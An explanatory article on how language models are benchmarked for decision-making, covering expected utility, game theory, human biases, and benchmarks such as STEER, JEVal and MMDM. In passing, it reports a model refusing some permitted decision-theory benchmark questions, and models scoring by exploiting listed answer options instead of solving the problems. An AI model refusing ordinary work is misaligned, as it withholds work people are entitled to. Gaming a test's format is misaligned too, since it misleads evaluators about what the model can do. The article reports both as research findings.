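# Decision-making benchmarks for language models: multiple-choice tests, games and risky choices

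## What are a model's decisions compared with?

A decision-making benchmark for language models is a set of choice problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their developers do not usually build in a theory of choice, so researchers find out how a model decides by giving it problems, often many times, and recording what it picks. Psychologists and economists have studied people this way since the middle of the twentieth century, and many of the problems come from their experiments.

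The problems fall into three kinds. A multiple-choice test describes a situation and lists possible answers, exactly one of which counts as correct. For example, a firm has spent $9 million on a product that will cost another $1 million to finish and will then bring in $500,000 in sales. Should the firm finish or stop? It should stop, because the $9 million is gone either way and finishing would lose another $500,000. In a game, what a player earns also depends on someone else's choice. For example, you have $100 to divide with a stranger, who can accept your offer or reject it and leave you both with nothing. How much do you offer? A gamble problem offers a choice between options with known odds, such as $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing.

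Multiple-choice tests, games and risky choices overlap. A choice between two gambles is also a two-option multiple-choice question. The "Bomb Risk Game", a standard task in experimental economics, is called a game but is a risky choice made by a single player, who decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each, and loses everything if one of them holds the bomb.

A benchmark's scoring matters more than its format, because the same choice can score well or badly depending on what it is compared with. Researchers compare a model's choices with the correct answer according to a theory of rational choice, the answer most people give, or the full spread of people's answers. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice benchmark of economic rationality, lets users decide whether to reward rational behaviour or humanlike behaviour, including human biases.

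### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the gamble, that is 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 = $60, compared with $50 for the certain option. Over hundreds of rounds, someone who always gambled would make about $10 more per round than someone who always took the $50. A chooser who cares only about expected value is *risk-neutral* and would gamble here.

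It does not follow that taking the $50 is a mistake. The standard theory of rational choice concerns expected utility, which is the same kind of average taken over how much the chooser values each outcome:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of (probability × utility)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* credits Daniel Bernoulli with arguing in 1738 that the richer a person is, the less an extra coin is worth to them. In his example, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper cannot.

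Suppose a chooser values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth twice as much as $25, not four times as much. The certain $50 has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 + 0.4 × √0 = 6. It is therefore rational for this chooser to take the $50.

That calculation applies the square root to the prize alone, as if the chooser owned nothing else. If it is applied to total wealth instead, the same person should gamble even if they already have just $25, because gambling then scores 8.71 and playing safe scores 8.66. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reviews a general result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Somebody who maximises expected utility, and who at every level of wealth would turn down a coin flip between winning $105 and losing $100, must also turn down a coin flip between losing $2,000 and winning any amount. Diminishing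 value can justify caution when a large share of a person's wealth is at stake, but it is a poor explanation of why financially comfortable people are cautious over $50.

A benchmark with an answer key needs one right answer to each question, and its makers usually get one by assuming risk neutrality. Raman and colleagues explicitly treat money as having linear utility (each dollar is worth as much as the last) because this gives an easily understood reference point, not because they think it is right in every circumstance. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares models with an imaginary agent, *economicus*, who always maximises expected payoff. By both standards, it is wrong to take a sure $50 over a gamble with a higher expected payoff, but under expected utility theory it may be a reasonable choice, depending on the chooser's utilities.

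### Nash equilibrium

Games bring in a further difficulty, since the best choice can depend on what the other player does. The usual theoretical answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known illustration. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With some convenient dollar amounts, the payoffs might be:

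| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $3 each | You $0, other $5 |
| **You defect** | You $5, other $0 | $1 each |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, T > R > P > S, not their exact sizes. T is the *temptation* payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates ($5 here), R is the *reward* for mutual cooperation ($3), P is the *punishment* for mutual defection ($1) and S is the *sucker's* payoff for cooperating alone ($0).

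If the other player cooperates, you earn $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection pays better in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation, and the same holds for the other player. Both therefore defect and get $1 each, although they would have preferred the $3 each from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can do better by switching alone.

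The prisoner's dilemma has an unusually clear right answer for a player who cares only about their own payoff, because that player need not guess what the other will do. In most games, the best move depends on that guess. In the $100 division above, a proposer who expects a stranger interested only in money should offer next to nothing, but would often leave with nothing if the stranger resented the offer and rejected it. Raman and colleagues avoid this problem by asking explicitly for an equilibrium strategy where the best move would otherwise depend on beliefs about the other player. This tests whether a model can work out the equilibrium, but not whether playing it would be wise.

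### How people actually choose

People depart from these theories in regular ways. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) takes one of its test questions from a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked one group to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Most took the certain $500. A different group imagined receiving $2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most gambled. But both questions offer the same final sums, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. No utility function over final wealth produces a strict preference for the certain option in one question and for the gamble in the other.

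This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by wording alone. In another classic version, the share of people choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the experimenters described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) uses this version as its human comparison. People also give extra weight to certainty and to small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to describe such patterns. In their theory, losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of items, though some effects were weaker than in the original study.

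People also depart from game theory's predictions when they play games. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the result could not show that defecting in a single-round game is irrational. Later theories describe human play as limited look-ahead (level-k reasoning) or noisy choice (quantal response equilibrium).

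How people *should* choose is still disputed. Stefánsson reports that most economists concede that expected utility describes behaviour badly but still accept it as the standard of rational choice, and that a number of philosophers defend some preferences that violate it as reasonable.

### One gamble, three rankings

Suppose that 70% of people take the $50 in the earlier example and 30% gamble (these figures are invented). Three models answer the same question many times. One always gambles, one always takes the $50, and one takes the $50 in 70% of its answers. The table below counts the option with the higher expected value as the correct answer.

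| Model's behaviour | Correct answers | Agreement with the most common human answer | Distance from the human 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gambles | 100% | 0% | 70 points |
| Always takes the $50 | 0% | 100% | 30 points |
| Takes the $50 70% of the time | 30% | 70% | 0 points |

Each model ranks first under one comparison. Ranking the models by correct answers reverses the order given by how often they match the most common human answer. The model that varies its choice ranks first only when the comparison uses the full spread of answers.

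If the square-root chooser becomes the standard of correctness, the first column changes to 0%, 100% and 70%, the same figures as the second. The item then cannot distinguish a model that weighs utilities from one that gives the popular answer. This is one reason researchers like problems where the theory's answer differs from the majority's. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, for example, the choices of the 360 human participants had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the payoff maximiser, so no model could have closely resembled both.

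Published benchmarks use versions of all three columns. Bini and colleagues sort each answer as rational, human-like (what most people chose, where that is irrational) or neither. The "neither" category matters because it separates plain mistakes from human caution and bold calculation. If the example also offered a 40% chance of $100, a model that picked it would be making a plain mistake, since the same prize was available at better odds.

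*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) scores the popular answer and the spread of answers separately. To score the popular answer, it draws one answer from the model and one from a random person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 70% of people take $50 and 30% gamble instead. A model that always takes the $50 wins whenever the person drawn is a gambler, which is 30% of the time. People matched against other people win only 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), so a model whose answers never vary scores higher than people do. The paper acknowledges this and adds measures of distributional fit, which compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's.

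A model can match the spread of human choices exactly even if its choices vary for a different reason. Ge and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and pooled their human participants into a single distribution. In such a pool, a 70/30 split among 360 people would mean that 252 took the $50 and 108 gambled, and each of them might well answer the same way tomorrow. A model's 70/30 split over repeated runs comes from the same model answering differently from one run to the next. Choice shares alone are therefore not enough to explain why a person or a model chose as they did. Separate evidence is needed to show that a model chooses correctly, that it chooses as people do, and that it chooses for human-like reasons.

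### Conversational, reasoning and decision models

The results also depend heavily on the kind of model. A conversational model is tuned for dialogue and answers without long prior reasoning, while a reasoning model has had further training to work through a problem at length before it answers. When Ge and colleagues compared the choices of 20 models, they found two clusters that matched this distinction, with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat in the conversational cluster and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the reasoning cluster. Among the leading models, correlations were above 0.8 within each cluster and typically 0.6 or lower across clusters.

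Decision models, which are newer, return a probability for each listed option in one step, without writing any reasoning. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. The model should assign 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to passing the case on and 0.04 to asking for more information. Developers often build such a model from an ordinary language model. They give it a prompt that lists the options under letters and ends where the answer's letter would go. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software keeps the probabilities for the option letters and rescales them to add up to one. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, then train the model so that this immediate answer matches the one it would have reached after reasoning.

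Research on decision models is very young, since TypeSafe AI released the best-known one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The boundary of the class is not strict, as *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes decision models that can also deliberate before they answer.

A decision model gives two outputs, a probability for each option and a chosen option, which is whichever has the highest probability. Its score can depend on which output is used. Suppose a model returns 0.7 for the $50 and 0.3 for the gamble. Its chosen option is always the $50, which puts it in the second row of the table above, but its probabilities put it in the third row, where it matches people exactly. Imperatrice and colleagues found that the two outputs also differed on one framing problem, where a change from gains to losses moved Jev's probability for the risky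 option by 34 percentage points on average while its chosen answer hardly changed.

### Human-like choices or sound ones

The best comparison depends on what the model is for. Economists and survey researchers would like to use models as stand-ins for people, so that they can test a policy on a simulated population before trying it on a real one. Saxena and colleagues explain that older simulations use hand-written rules of behaviour, which may stop holding once a policy changes and people adapt to it, and that the usual alternative in economics assumes perfectly rational agents, which people are not. A good stand-in should therefore reproduce human mistakes. It should also reproduce the variety among people, because differences between households affect how a whole economy responds. A simulated population in which everyone takes the $50 matches the typical person but leaves out the 30% who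 gamble.

Banks and financial technology firms are bringing language models into financial advice and risk assessment, as Bini and colleagues note. In advice, a human-like answer can be a defect, because a customer gains nothing from a recommendation that flips when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The risk-neutral answer key is not quite the right standard either. Somebody who needs $50 for tonight's bus home should not be advised to give up a certain $50 for a gamble with an expected value of $60. Sound advice would maximise expected utility using the customer's own utilities, so a benchmark question that omits them can test the arithmetic but not whether the advice suits the person.

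## How well do models pick the correct option in multiple-choice decision tests?

Many decision problems have the same right answer whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, as with the firm that should abandon its loss-making product. Multiple-choice benchmarks test whether models can find such answers. Scores range from no better than guessing to 98%, depending on the model, its release date and the subject.

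### STEER and its syllabus

Raman and colleagues designed the STEER benchmark in 2024. They divided decision theory and game theory into 64 "elements" of rationality, each a separate skill, from arithmetic, probability and logic to strategic play against others. They used a language model to generate 24,500 questions covering 49 of the elements, an average of 500 each, and spot-checked the output. Grade levels rank the difficulty of the material.

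An invented question in the same style shows what such a test demands:

> A large shop and a small shop on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both open, the large shop earns $500 and the small shop loses $100. If only the large shop opens, it earns $800. If only the small shop opens, it earns $300. A closed shop earns nothing. Which outcome is a Nash equilibrium?
>
> A. Both open. B. Only the large shop opens. C. Only the small shop opens. D. Both stay closed.

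The answer is B. The large shop earns more by opening, whether or not the small shop opens, and the small shop would rather stay closed than lose $100. To find this answer, a model has to compare payoffs, notice that one option dominates another, and work out the best reply to a given move. Raman and colleagues drew a graph showing which elements depend on which others. If a model fails at equilibria, someone can use the graph to check whether it also fails at the steps they depend on.

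The STEER results, which cover 14 models, are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of its time, did well up to grade 5 but scored at chance level from grade 9 upwards. Some of the shortfall may be due to the questions. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), which used a larger pool of about 600,000 STEER questions, describes the game-theory items as "noisier" than the rest and supplements them with payoff matrices from another dataset.

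### Correcting scores for guessing

A model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right, and one that guesses between two gets about 50%, so raw accuracies from questions of different sizes are not comparable. STEER corrects for this with "normalized accuracy": the gap between a model's accuracy and the accuracy of guessing, divided by the accuracy of guessing. Raman and colleagues state that the result lies between -1 and 1. With two options it does. With four options, a perfect model scores

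(1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3

and the range runs from -1 to 3. In general, the highest possible score is the number of options minus one.

The slip is harmless when every question has four options, since it stretches all the models' scores equally. It matters when somebody averages over questions of different sizes. Suppose one model is perfect on a four-option element and guesses on a two-option element, while another model does the reverse. Their averages are 1.5 and 0.5, though each has mastered one element and knows nothing of the other. A better formula divides by the room above chance:

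chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing then scores 0 and perfection scores 1 for any number of options, and the two models tie at 0.5.

### STEER-ME: solving the problem or trying the options

STEER concentrates on strategic situations and leaves out much of ordinary economics. A small farm choosing between wheat and corn, for example, does not need to reason strategically about other farms, because its harvest is too small to move the market price. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) divided this non-strategic reasoning into another 58 elements, such as choosing how much to produce or working out how a tax affects buyers and sellers. They wrote questions for roughly half of these (the paper gives counts of 30, 35 and 37 in different places).

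The researchers also changed how they made the questions. They first wrote templates by hand, with blanks for the numbers. A language model, mainly GPT-4o, rewrote each template for other settings and points of view, so that a student buying textbooks might become a man buying hockey sticks. The researchers corrected versions that got the economics wrong, and a program filled in the blanks and computed the answers. They spot-checked 500 templates per element and judged 99.88% of them valid. Because the program can produce new questions, a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

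The team tested 27 models, from Llama-2 7B to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview was the most accurate on the 13 elements it was given, and it did well even on profit maximisation, where every other model scored close to chance. Weak mathematics explained part of the difficulty. Models that were better at exponents lost less accuracy when an economic problem involved exponents (a correlation of 0.77), the kind of dependency the original STEER graph was meant to expose.

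In one question, John makes leather wallets. With *K* units of capital he produces 3.97*K*^0.45 wallets, and he has 3.3 units now. Tomorrow's price will be 2.70 with probability 0.24, 2.14 with probability 0.42 or 3.52 with probability 0.34. Adding *x* units of capital costs *x*², and John values tomorrow's revenue at 37% of its face amount. Should he add 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 or 0.09 units?

The expected price is about 2.74, so John wants the *x* that maximises

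0.37 × 2.74 × 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)^0.45 − *x*²

The textbook method is to take the derivative and set it to zero, which gives about 0.44. But a test-taker can skip the calculus and put each option into the formula:

| Added capital | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 |
| 0.09 | 6.97 |

GPT-4o took this shortcut. So did every correct answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Raman and colleagues checked on profit maximisation.

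The researchers tested how much the models relied on the options by having them reason before seeing the list. GPT-4o's accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, where guessing would score 25%. They also replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer a quarter of the time. When it was right, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. When the models had to write the answer without a list, none of those tested exceeded 10%; o1-preview was not tested this way. A model that reaches a slightly wrong answer can still get the question right by picking the nearest option, and this accounted for most of the difference between seeing the list late and having no list.

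Seeing the answer options can also raise reasoning models' scores. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance when shown the options without the question.

The shortcut of comparing the options and taking the best is sound when a manager has four budgets to choose from. But when a manager asks how much to invest, there are no listed options to compare, so a multiple-choice score will overstate how much the model can help.

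Some problems asked for the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In 51.2% of its errors on these problems, GPT-4o instead solved a more familiar textbook exercise, finding the most satisfying purchase that a fixed budget allowed. This is a worrying mistake in an adviser because the working looks competent and a client may not notice that it answers a different question.

Small cues also affected accuracy. When a question required adding up the demand of many consumers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 38% if the correct answer had five digits and 72% if it had six. Large numbers among the options seem to have made the model more likely to multiply by the number of consumers.

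### What newer models can do

No scores appear to have been published for 2026 models on STEER or STEER-ME. The closest current evidence comes from DTBench, a test of decision theory. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside two other benchmarks. As of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's 407 scored questions correctly, with Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, answering those that Fable 5 refused. Guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, so the chance-corrected score is 0.97.

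DTBench covers a narrower subject than STEER, though hardly an elementary one. It tests reasoning about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Defecting earns more against any fixed move by the copy. But the copy will presumably do whatever you do, so you will each get $3 if you cooperate or $1 if you defect. Evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best news about the outcome, recommends cooperating. Questions about what the theory recommends have definite answers, but whether to follow it is disputed, so the benchmark has another 130 questions about models' attitudes that do not count towards accuracy.

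A model that answers DTBench's questions almost perfectly would probably do far better on the higher grades of STEER than GPT-4 Turbo did. This is an inference from one test to another, though, and DTBench has none of the long calculations that models got wrong on STEER-ME.

### Accuracy tests for decision models

Decision models answer in one step, so they cannot write out the intermediate steps of John's wallet problem. Their developers intend them for quick judgements, such as which department should handle a complaint or whether a message breaks a rule. Researchers built several benchmarks for them within weeks of Jev's release.

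Duan and colleagues assembled JEVal in October 2026 from 36 existing datasets. Its 11,257 questions, in English and Chinese, cover ten areas including medicine, law, finance and mathematics. In most questions the model picks one option from a list, and in some it makes a true-or-false judgement or gives a rating. The researchers tested 25 model configurations, including ordinary language models with and without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the 10,938 choice and true-or-false questions.

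| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | Without reasoning | 80.93% | 0.116 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | After reasoning | 80.37% | 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | After reasoning | 79.49% | 0.101 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Decision model | 79.24% | 0.015 |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.38% | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Without reasoning | 73.81% | 0.170 |

The best decision models score close to the best other models. Duan and colleagues built one of them, SII-Decision-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B. It answers a typical question in about a tenth of a second and still matches Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, which suggests that a model can learn to reach in one step most of what it would otherwise work out through long reasoning on questions of this kind. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence they needed, and fell behind in medicine, finance and law, where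 questions often require specialist knowledge.

Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. A group with 80% average confidence and 75% correct answers is off by 0.05. Such errors matter because the most probable option isn't always the best choice when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability that a payment is genuine and 0.1 that it is fraudulent. If approving a fraudulent payment costs $1,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $20, approving has an expected cost of $100 and delaying has an expected cost of $18. The bank should therefore delay the payment, even though it is very probably genuine. *TypedBench* (2026), another test of decision models, includes a score for decisions with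 unequal costs.

JEVal's questions have definite answers, so its calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A low error therefore does not show that the model can estimate the probabilities of uncertain outcomes. In separate experiments with known probabilities, Duan and colleagues found that decision models could often name the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability.

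They also tested Jev on τ-bench, where a model must complete a task over many steps using software tools. Choosing each next action with Jev shortened the typical run but lowered the success rate, mainly because errors accumulated. If any single mistake ruins the task, a model that makes the right choice 95% of the time will get through 20 independent steps only 36% of the time.

Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran the decision model Jev on 37 public datasets. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Jev scored 95–99% on several well-known ones and beat Qwen3.8-27B, which also answered in one step, on 27 of the 37. Jev did worse at grading work against a rubric and in languages with little training data. Its scores fell almost to chance when the researchers removed the question and left the options, so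 the options alone did not reveal the answers.

DecisionBench 1.0, by Stephen Solka, has 43 tasks and up to 255 options per question. Like JEVal, it consists mainly of reused questions, which a model may have seen in training.

### MMDM: several right answers and conflicting options

Shen, Zong and colleagues (November 2026) built MMDM (Massive Multitask Decision Making) to make memorised answers less useful. They rewrote existing questions, recombined source material into new decisions, and wrote programs that generate rules and compute the correct answers. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone. MMDM has 5,448 questions in 16 categories, with between 2 and 1,024 options per question, and uses three scoring rules. Shen and colleagues tested 28 decision models on it.

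- **Single answer (4,112 questions).** The correct option must have a higher probability than every other option. A tie counts as wrong.
- **Several answers (633 questions).** Every valid option must have a higher probability than every invalid one. If three of ten tools would do the job, those three must fill the top three places.
- **Probabilities (703 questions).** The model's probabilities should match the true ones. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better.

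WeMM-JEV 27B, an open model, had the best results on both kinds of question with fixed answers. It got 76.00% of the single-answer questions right, compared with 25.35% for guessing, and 36.81% of the multi-answer questions, compared with 3.28%. After correcting for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, it scored 0.68 and 0.35. The gap is therefore not fully explained by multi-answer questions being harder to guess.

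Under the multi-answer rule, one misplaced option makes the whole answer wrong, but the model never has to decide how many options are valid. A person choosing tools from a catalogue would need to do that. An accuracy of 36.81% may therefore overstate how often a model would return exactly the right set if it also had to make that decision.

In one multi-answer question, eight reports make claims about one another. Hazel's report, for instance, says that Maple's is false. The claims are consistent only if Hazel's report is false and the other seven are true. Jev, Microsoft Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider-V1.2 all ranked Hazel's report above at least one true report. Jev gave Hazel's report a probability of 0.120, only slightly below the 0.125 that an even split among the eight would give.

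Models also struggled with questions whose options depend on one another, which Shen and colleagues call option logic, when only one answer was correct. Constraint planning requires a choice that satisfies several conditions at once.

| Single-answer accuracy | World knowledge | Option logic | Constraint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 30.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| WeMM-JEV 27B | 81.0% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
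| Perplexity Decider-V1.2 | 78.8% | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| Jev 1.14.0 | 63.4% | 38.2% | 42.7% |

After correction for chance, the Perplexity model scores 0.69 on world knowledge, 0.46 on constraint planning and 0.38 on option logic, so option logic is its weakest area. Constraint planning looks harder than option logic in the raw figures for both the WeMM and Perplexity models, but its questions offer so many options that guessing almost never works. STEER's formula would give the Perplexity model about 1.6 for world knowledge and 10.7 for constraint planning, which would make it look far better at planning.

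In one MMDM workflow question, a document needs a certificate for its final version before publication, and some of the other steps change its text. Perplexity's model chose a sensible-looking order, approving the document first and editing it afterwards, which makes the approval worthless. Jev and Microsoft Decision-1 chose a valid order. MMDM includes only models that answer in one step, so its results cannot show whether reasoning first would have prevented such mistakes. On JEVal, reasoning raised the accuracy of the open-weight language models by six to nine points, but JEVal does not report results for interdependent options separately.

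The number of options also affects how models compare. Jev and Microsoft Decision-1 are about seven points apart on questions with two to four options, and more than 37 points apart on questions with over 128. A test with only short lists of options would be a poor guide to which model to use for searching a large catalogue.

On the probability questions, more than half of the 28 models did worse than a model that spread its probability evenly over the options, which would have an average error of 0.205. WeMM-JEV 27B, the most accurate model on the other questions, had an error of 0.233. Overconfidence can push a model's error above that of an even spread, even if the model always picks the likelier outcome. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, a model that answers 100% and 0% has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while an even split has an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

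Jev had the lowest average error, at 0.110, but still misjudged an easy case. In it, an inspector draws three records from a set of nine, one of which is missing a stamp. The sample scores 3 if it includes the faulty record and 4 if it does not. The chance of a 3 is one third, but Jev estimated it at 0.59.

### Comparing scores with people's

STEER, STEER-ME, JEVal and MMDM have no human baseline. They compare models with an answer key, with guessing or with each other, so they cannot show whether a model decides better than a person would or makes the same mistakes. For example, the 36.81% result doesn't show whether people would do as badly as Jev on puzzles with eight reports that contradict one another, or would solve most of them with pencil and paper.

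Some answer keys come from people. For example, MMDM includes questions about which of two responses people preferred. These labels record past judgements, but they don't show how often a new person would agree with them, which we would need to know to compare models with people.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people. It uses questionnaires, reasoning tests and games from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective behaviour. Many of these were designed for people and had already been used in experiments, so the researchers took human scores from earlier studies. The main comparison covers models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and Llama 2, which are all old by 2026 standards. There appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on this benchmark.

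The stronger models beat people on scientific reasoning and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, but people did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. The stronger models also generally showed fewer of the common human biases that the benchmark tests for.

Some of the scores have little to do with choosing well. On the Need for Cognition scale, people report how much they enjoy mental effort, and Zhou and colleagues count a higher answer as more rational. A language model's answer only describes itself, so a model could report enjoying hard thinking and still do badly at arithmetic. The human scores are also rough, since they come from different studies with different participants. The researchers acknowledge that tired or careless participants can lower human scores, and that models may have been trained on the questionnaires.

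In game theory, the best model was text-bison, a 2023 Google model, which scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 for people. Most models scored below people, and the lowest score was 0.36. One of the games, an auction, had no human result, so the human average seems to cover fewer games than the models' averages.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that most models find games too complex. Yet almost all of these models scored above people in the benchmark's section on collective behaviour, which also consists partly of games. The scoring may explain some of this contrast. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark counts defection as rational because it is the equilibrium. When the game repeats without end, the benchmark rewards players for cooperating to reach a high joint payoff. A model that tends to cooperate would therefore look less rational than people on the first measure and more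 rational on the second, even if it understood both games.

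## Do models share human biases when they choose?

A bias is a consistent shift in choices caused by something that should not affect them. Suppose people see a random number before guessing the price of a used car, and a high number raises their average guess by $500. A model whose guesses also rise by about $500 has the same bias. If its guesses rise by $50 or $5,000, it has the bias at a different strength. If its guesses fall, or if they change with something that people ignore, the model has a bias that people don't.

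### Classic questions about preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues asked 12 language models 16 questions taken from experiments on people, putting each question to each model 100 times. Six of the questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and waiting, and ten concern beliefs, such as how likely an event is. The models came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results don't cover newer ones.

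One preference question uses two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No belief about the second urn justifies both choices, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance there, and the two chances must add up to 100%. The four large, newer models in the study all chose the first urn for both bets every time.

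The same models did better on beliefs. None of them thought that a run of heads makes tails more likely, for example.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These four models answered belief questions more rationally than older or smaller models, but preference questions less rationally. Compared with older models from the same companies, they gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often on beliefs and 23 points less often on preferences. Compared with smaller models of their own generation, they did so 24 points more often on beliefs and 33 points less often on preferences. They also gave human-like answers to preference questions about 22 points more often than the smaller models,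 but that difference was not statistically significant.

The size comparison is rough, because most of the companies do not publish their models' sizes. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although it came out a year later and scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test. They suspect that preferences became more human-like because developers train models on human ratings of the models' answers, but they did not test this.

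In a forecasting task, even the large models' beliefs were only partly rational. The models saw a chart of a series in which each value depended partly on the one before. People tend to overestimate that dependence, and so did the smaller models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated it about correctly when forecasting the next value, but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of formula had produced the series made their forecasts of the next value worse.

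### Instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases through prompting. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Telling it to answer as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points.

Longer instructions did not make the models' answers more rational. On three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The models may also have treated the summary as a description of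 how to answer, despite the warning.

Corrections can also reduce one bias and worsen another. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised the average accuracy of three models by 6.6 points on framing effects, but lowered it by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards) and by 16.6 points on mental accounting (treating money differently according to its source or purpose). A less biased model is also not always a better decision-maker. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that the rules of thumb behind human biases often work well.

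### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

Psychologists attribute many biases to quick, intuitive judgement, so reasoning models might show fewer of them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 30 workplace problems on a numbered scale. Each problem came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer.

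bias score = (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (number of scale points − 1)

In Kraishan's scoring, a positive score means that a model's answers shifted in the direction of the human bias. All seven models showed anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, with an average score of about 0.16. For example, if an irrelevant high number moves the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 6.6, the score is the shift divided by the scale's range, or 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

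In all seven models, framing had the opposite effect to the one it has on people, with an average score of −0.34. An auditor who checked only for the human framing effect would miss that the models' answers clearly depended on the wording. Three other biases were also reversed in every model, including the tendency to keep investing in a failing project. Each bias was tested with only five problems, so those three reversals could be due to the choice of problems.

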